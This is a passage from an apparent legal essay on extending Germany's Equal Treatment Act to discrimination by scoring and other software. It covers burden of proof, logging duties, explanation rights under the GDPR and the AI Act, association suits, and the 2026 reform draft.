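The objection is weaker against number 9 than Martini makes it sound. AGG-Hopping is a problem in employment law, which the Act already covers and number 9 would not change. A job applicant can demand up to three months' pay even if a better candidate would have got the job. Consumers can rarely expect as much, and Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh describe the returns on consumer claims as usually rather low. Courts can also dismiss abusive claims. In Kratzer (2016), another German case, the European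 Court of Justice held that EU equality law does not protect someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation.

Software might make bad-faith claims more common, because requesting a hundred loan offers online takes far less effort than writing a hundred job applications. But someone who sends a bank identical details under a German and a Turkish name may want compensation, or may honestly want to test whether the bank's software discriminates. Lawmakers would do better to address bad faith directly than to leave whole areas of life outside the Act because of it.

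The narrower version, which would cover only scoring, is easier to justify. Scoring is a recognisable practice with serious consequences, and a clause about it would not apply to most spreadsheets. The Act's treatment of private insurance is also a precedent. The Act covers all private insurance, even though insurers assess each customer individually, and lets insurers consider characteristics such as age or disability if they follow recognised principles of risk calculation. Treating scored loans similarly would fit the existing system better than a clause for all software.

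Martini's wording would need some changes. Read literally, it covers contracts "concluded" on the basis of a score but not a bank's refusal to conclude one, which is often the worse outcome. A court would probably read the clause more broadly, but lawmakers could mention refusals explicitly. The term "consumer contract" also requires a business on the other side. A landlord who lets twelve flats as a private investment may not count as a business, so the narrower version could leave them out.

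Face recognition fits less easily because it is a method rather than an area of life, so the objection to treating software differently from people applies here too. If a shop's cameras mistake Black customers for known shoplifters more often than white ones, the Act's ban on ethnic discrimination may already apply, because the shop is open to the public. A clause on face recognition would be most useful where cameras misidentify people who neither have nor seek a contract with the operator.

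### The 2023 report and the Data Ethics Commission

Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh reject Martini's general clause but adopt something very close to his narrower proposal. Citing his book, they would extend section 2(1) to consumer contracts whose terms are based on scoring or profiling. They argue that such contracts involve a structural imbalance between the parties, which brings the constitutional principle of equality into private law. Their agreement with Martini is some support for the narrower proposal. Oddly, they also consider section 19 wide enough already. If it is, the amendment would mostly clarify the law.

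They go beyond Martini by changing what counts as discrimination. They would add "relationships" to the protected grounds in section 1, because software often judges people by others it links them to. Their example is COMPAS, which took account of crime, drug use and gang membership among a person's family, friends and neighbours. The existing grounds help only if those other people belong to a protected group, as in the Bulgarian case. The new ground would also help the resident near Mainz station whose neighbours pay their bills late but don't belong to a protected group.

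This closes a gap left by number 9, but it may open the list of grounds much further than the two professors intend. They say the list would remain closed, yet they also want to include relationships that consist only of a statistical correlation. Apple users are related in that way, as are the members of almost any group that software can form. A bank would even have to justify asking about a spouse's debts. A ground limited to family, friends and neighbours would be easier to apply.

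Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh would also mention algorithmic systems expressly in section 3(2), which defines indirect discrimination by reference to neutral "provisions, criteria or procedures". They fear that courts might take "procedures" to mean only formal legal ones. The change seems unnecessary, because the German word *Verfahren* comes from the EU directives, whose English text has "practice", and using a program to select customers is clearly a practice. The hours worked in Martini's appraisal system are a criterion in any case. Naming software only in the definition of indirect discrimination might also do harm, because an operator could argue that software never discriminates directly, although the Austrian employment service's formula did so by openly deducting points for being a woman.

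The two professors' most useful addition is their proposal to make developers and service providers liable too. The Act already binds a landlord or employer who uses a program, and Martini concentrates on these operators. But a small landlord usually can't inspect or change a letting portal's ranking. If the portal corrected it once, that would help applicants to every landlord who uses the portal. The professors suggest amending section 2 to extend liability in this way. Since that section deals with the areas of life the Act covers, lawmakers would also have to say elsewhere what a rejected applicant can demand from a developer with whom the applicant has no contract. The operator should remain liable as well, because the applicant may not know who wrote the program.

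The Data Ethics Commission took a position between these proposals in its report of October 2019. It favoured extending equality law to specific situations in which automated data analysis or an automated decision procedure disadvantages someone, which resembles Martini's narrower version. It also wanted lawmakers to act against disadvantages based on group characteristics that the law does not protect, which went further than his number 9. Martini sat on the Commission, so its support for the extension is not independent of his own.

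## Proving discrimination by software and enforcing the law

A rejected applicant may have a good claim under the Equal Treatment Act and still lose, because claimants in German civil courts normally have to prove every fact their claim depends on. But under Section 22 of the Act, the claimant only has to prove facts that suggest discrimination on a protected ground. The other side must then prove that it did not break the Act.

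The Federal Labour Court asks whether the indications make discrimination more likely than not. In 2010, the court found it enough that an employer had advertised for a "young" lawyer and then ignored an older applicant. Software seldom leaves such obvious evidence. Loan applicants see only their own rejection and can't tell whether other people with the same finances were approved.

### Danfoss and Meister

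The European Court of Justice dealt with opaque decisions in the Danfoss case of 1989, long before learning software became a concern. A Danish company paid individual supplements, and its employees could not work out how these were determined. Their union compared the pay of 157 employees and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average. The Court held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

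That reasoning would suit a scoring program well, but somebody has to produce the comparison first. The Danish union could do so because it had the wages of a whole group, whereas someone who applies for a loan online doesn't know the other applicants.

Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, had no figures to support her claim. She applied twice to a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. In 2012 the European Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to learn whom the company had hired or why. It added that a refusal to give any information could count as one indication of discrimination among others. The Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim the following year. A company's silence can therefore strengthen a case but will rarely be enough on its own.

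### Martini's graded burden of proof

Martini compares people affected by software with patients and with the victims of defective products, who also have to prove events they could not observe. He cites a 1968 judgment about a farmer whose hens died of fowl plague after a vet had vaccinated them against it with a contaminated vaccine. The farmer could not know what had gone wrong in the factory, so the Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault.

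Under his rule, the claimant presents facts that make it more likely than not that a forbidden factor, such as sex, entered the decision. The operator can respond with logs of what the program did, proof that it supervised the program adequately, or other evidence that rebuts the presumed link. It may have to reveal much about its system, including parts of the code, and is liable if it refuses.

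The first step is hardly new, since Martini cites the Federal Labour Court's case law on the Equal Treatment Act for the same standard of probability. His rule would matter more in cases the Act does not cover, for example when someone sues over a violation of personality rights and cannot rely on section 22.

His rule is weaker than section 22 in one respect, because an operator could escape liability by showing that it had supervised its software properly. Section 22 requires the operator to prove that there was no breach, and even a careful bank can discriminate indirectly. Proof of supervision makes sense when a court must decide whether the operator was at fault, but lawmakers should not let it replace the stricter rule in the Act.

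Operators need logs to answer a claim. In 2017 Martini wanted to make extensive logging compulsory in sensitive fields, adjusted to the risk and to the size of the business, with exceptions for hardship. In 2019 he added a milder option for uses that are not highly sensitive. Operators could decide how much to record, but a court would reverse the burden of proof if the logs were missing or inadequate. Once the claimant pointed to signs of unlawful processing, the operator would have to prove that the system had met every legal requirement at the time of the decision.

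German medical law already has a similar rule. If a doctor fails to record an important and necessary measure in the patient's file, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. The European Commission proposed a comparable rule for AI in its 2022 draft of the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but it has no rule on how a failure to keep them affects a discrimination case.

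### A rejected loan applicant

Suppose a woman of Turkish origin applies online for a loan of €10,000 and a program turns her down. The Act covers ethnic discrimination in publicly offered loans, so section 22 applies. She suspects that the bank gives lower scores to people from her district, but neither section 22 nor Martini's rule helps her yet, because she has no evidence beyond the rejection itself.

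She could apply again under a German name. According to the explanatory memorandum to the Act, such tests can count as indications of discrimination, but a bank checks identities and credit records, so an invented customer would not pass. Changing the name would also reveal nothing if the program uses the postcode rather than the name.

A consumer association might therefore collect the results of 40 people with similar incomes and debts. Suppose the bank accepted 6 of the 20 applicants of Turkish origin and 11 of the 20 others. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the shares were the same among 400 people, 60 of 200 against 110 of 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and a court would probably require the bank to explain the gap.

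The bank's logs might now show that she had two unpaid loans and that the program would have rejected her wherever she lived, which would defeat her claim. If the logs instead show that her postcode was decisive, the bank has to justify using it. If the bank has no logs, it will probably lose, but it would probably lose under section 22 as well, because it already bears the burden of proof at this stage.

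So Martini's rule adds less to this case than one might expect. Under it, the bank knows in advance what evidence it will need, which is a good reason to keep records. The option for missing logs may also take effect a little earlier than section 22, since Martini asks the claimant only to set out signs of unlawful processing. But the claimant still needs those signs, and most claimants could not obtain a sample of 400.

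In their 2023 opinion, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh also recommended easing the burden of proof under section 22 for software, along with duties to disclose information. The disclosure duties are more important. A court could ease the burden further by presuming discrimination whenever an operator uses opaque software, but a bank would then have to defend every loan rejection, even of applicants who plainly could not repay.

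### Notice and reasons

Martini wants operators to tell people when they use software in fields that are sensitive for basic rights, preferably with an easily recognised symbol, and to explain individual results afterwards. He admits that this departs from ordinary private law, which does not normally require a landlord or bank to give reasons. Even the Equal Treatment Act does not strictly require them. He justifies the exception by the errors peculiar to software, which treats correlations as causes. The duty would not extend to revealing source code or other people's data.

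At the time of writing, Martini thought the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offered little help in proving discrimination, because its duty to explain a system's logic is tied to Article 22, which covers only fully automated decisions. He argued that credit scoring as such was not covered, because a score only prepares the decision a bank then makes.

The European Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, and a woman who had been refused a loan. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise the agency could say that it had made no decision, while the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

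In February 2025 the Court went further in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit agency's automated check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

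This is close to the duty to give reasons that Martini could not find in the GDPR in 2019. It could also give the loan applicant her first indication of discrimination. If the agency has to tell her that she would have scored better at another address, she learns that her postcode affected her score and can look into who lives there. But an explanation of one case doesn't show how the program treats a group, and she would learn very little from an answer such as "your payment history was insufficient".

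Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects someone. It also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, which Martini had found missing from the GDPR. Systems that assess creditworthiness are generally high-risk. Since lawmakers have postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027, people probably can't make much use of Article 86 before then.

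### Control algorithms and official tests

A pattern across thousands of decisions is easier to find with access to the operator's system. Martini therefore proposes control algorithms, which examine a program's results using much the same statistical methods as the program itself. They look for signs of discrimination and for factors that carry unusual weight. They can also compare an operator's claims about its system with how the system behaves. In the loan applicant's case, a control algorithm could compare all the bank's decisions on people with similar finances, provided it had lawful access to data on their ethnic origin or a good estimate of it.

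Martini wants supervisory authorities to have a technical interface for testing the version of the software currently in use. A copy handed over months earlier may be of little use for checking a learning system. His main example is credit scoring. In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA campaign asked people to donate their credit reports so that volunteers could study the credit agency SCHUFA's formula from outside. He says the campaign soon reached its limits because the data were too few and too uniform.

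Martini prefers a federal technical unit that would help the existing authorities, rather than one new authority that would do all this itself. Data protection authorities know little about equality law, the Anti-Discrimination Agency knows little about data protection, and the constitution leaves most enforcement to the federal states. His proposal seems sensible, but a unit that only assists can't make up for an authority's lack of power to inspect.

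In camera proceedings, in which a court or authority examines confidential material without showing it to the other side, would protect trade secrets. This is harder in a civil trial, because a party is normally entitled to see the evidence used against it. Since April 2025 civil courts have been able to classify trade secrets as confidential and limit who sees them, but at least one person from each side must still have access. A bank may find that acceptable, since the claimant is not allowed to pass the information on.

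Martini decided against giving consumer associations the same interface because extensive tests could expose a company's most valuable secrets or disrupt its system. It is also not always clear whether a single odd result is a real fault, and there were no agreed standards for testing. He proposed instead that recognised associations could force the authority to carry out a test if they presented signs of unlawful conduct and showed that they could not otherwise use their right to sue.

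His concern about secrets is reasonable, but limiting the number of queries and imposing confidentiality rules would deal with part of it. The compromise also has a weakness he does not discuss, because an association must already have indications of discrimination to obtain the test that is supposed to supply them. The requirement is workable only if fairly weak signs are enough, such as a few dozen similar complaints about one bank.

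Article 77 of the AI Act creates a similar procedure for public bodies that protect fundamental rights, but not for private associations. These bodies can obtain the documentation of a high-risk system and, if that is not enough to establish discrimination, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

### What the Dutch case against Meta shows

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of discrimination without an interface. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without choosing men or women as the audience. Facebook showed receptionist jobs mostly to women and mechanic jobs mostly to men. Global Witness and the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found on 18 February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in the way Facebook showed job advertisements to Dutch users.

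The advertiser had asked for a mixed audience, but Meta's own figures for advertisers showed a divided one, so nobody needed to read Meta's code to find the split. Meta then had to explain it. The Institute's rulings are not binding, but Dutch and German rules on proof come from the same EU directives, so a German court could well treat such a test as an indication under section 22. The claimant would still have to show that the Equal Treatment Act binds Meta, which is not the employer.

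The test was possible because anyone can buy an advertisement and see who receives it. A bank doesn't publish its decisions by ethnic origin, so outsiders can't check them in the same way. A skewed audience also doesn't prove that a particular woman missed a particular job because of her sex, so it is much better evidence for an order to stop a practice than for an individual claim to compensation.

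### Suits by associations and competitors

Martini would let someone other than the victim sue, partly because people seldom go to court over a small loss, even if a judgment would benefit thousands. The Injunctions Act allows consumer associations to take companies to court over breaches of consumer law, and he would extend it to software in sensitive fields. An association could then act against a discriminatory program without finding a victim willing to be the claimant. Martini would reserve this right for vetted, registered non-profit associations and design the rules on legal costs to discourage abuse.

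Under section 23 of the Equal Treatment Act, anti-discrimination associations can so far only assist a claimant in court. Consumer associations gained a wider option in October 2023, when Germany introduced a collective action for claims that may affect at least 50 consumers. It could help rejected bank customers, but someone would still have to show that the bank's software discriminated against them.

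The civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes*, calls for recognised anti-discrimination associations to have the right to sue, partly because discrimination by software often shows up only in statistics. It also claims that the Act offers no way to challenge such cases. This is an exaggeration, because the Act covers decisions made with software, but it must feel largely true to a person without data.

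Martini would also let competitors send warning letters over discriminatory software. In Germany, a company can use such a letter to demand that a rival stop an unfair practice and pay the lawyer's costs. Competitors know the market and have an interest in stopping a rival who gains an advantage by breaking the law. Because lawyers have made a business of sending these letters for the fees, he would cap the costs at fixed amounts. A bank might also hesitate to complain about a rival's scoring method if it resembles its own.

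The arbitration body Martini proposes would be cheaper than going to court, and it would have state support and staff who understand software. It could settle a dispute over a single loan, and a bank might talk more openly there than in public. But unless the body can demand logs, it will lack the same evidence that a court does.

Finally, Martini wants more people to benefit once a court has established the facts. A civil judgment normally binds only the parties, so the next rejected customer has to bring a new case. Lawmakers could extend the judgment's effect, let courts forbid the practice towards everyone, or allow consumer associations to join an existing case and ask for such an order. But he notes that German civil courts rely on what the parties put before them, which may not be the whole truth. He also notes that the software may have changed completely by the time a judgment becomes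 final two years later. An order would therefore have to forbid a result, such as unjustified rejections linked to a district, rather than a particular version of the software.

### The 2026 reform

The reform of the Equal Treatment Act would improve enforcement modestly. According to the Bundesregierung, victims would have four months instead of two to assert their claims. The extra time could matter a good deal in cases involving software, because a company has one month to answer a request for information under the GDPR and can extend this by two more, so the answer may arrive after the current deadline. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte still considers four months far too short and would prefer three years, or at least twelve months.

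The ministries' draft of April 2026 would let the Anti-Discrimination Agency assist claimants in court or submit an opinion if the court asks for one. The draft also provides for a free arbitration body at the Agency, as Sozialverband VdK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026) explains. This is close to Martini's proposal, except that the body would deal with every kind of discrimination rather than specialise in software.

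Besides the changes for pregnancy and sex discrimination, the draft extends protection against sexual harassment to all the areas the Act covers. It contains nothing like Martini's number 9. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte found no provision for association suits and no rules on algorithms in the draft. None of the changes the organisation discusses concerns section 22, so the rule on proof would apparently stay as it is.

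In *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage* (2026), Stein objects that a longer deadline does not address the main problem at work, which is that employees depend on the employer they would have to sue. Her point applies less to rejected applicants, who have no job to lose, but they have even less access to the employer's records than employees do.

The EU directives behind the changes to the Agency's role required Germany to act by 19 June 2026, but the bill was still pending at the end of October.
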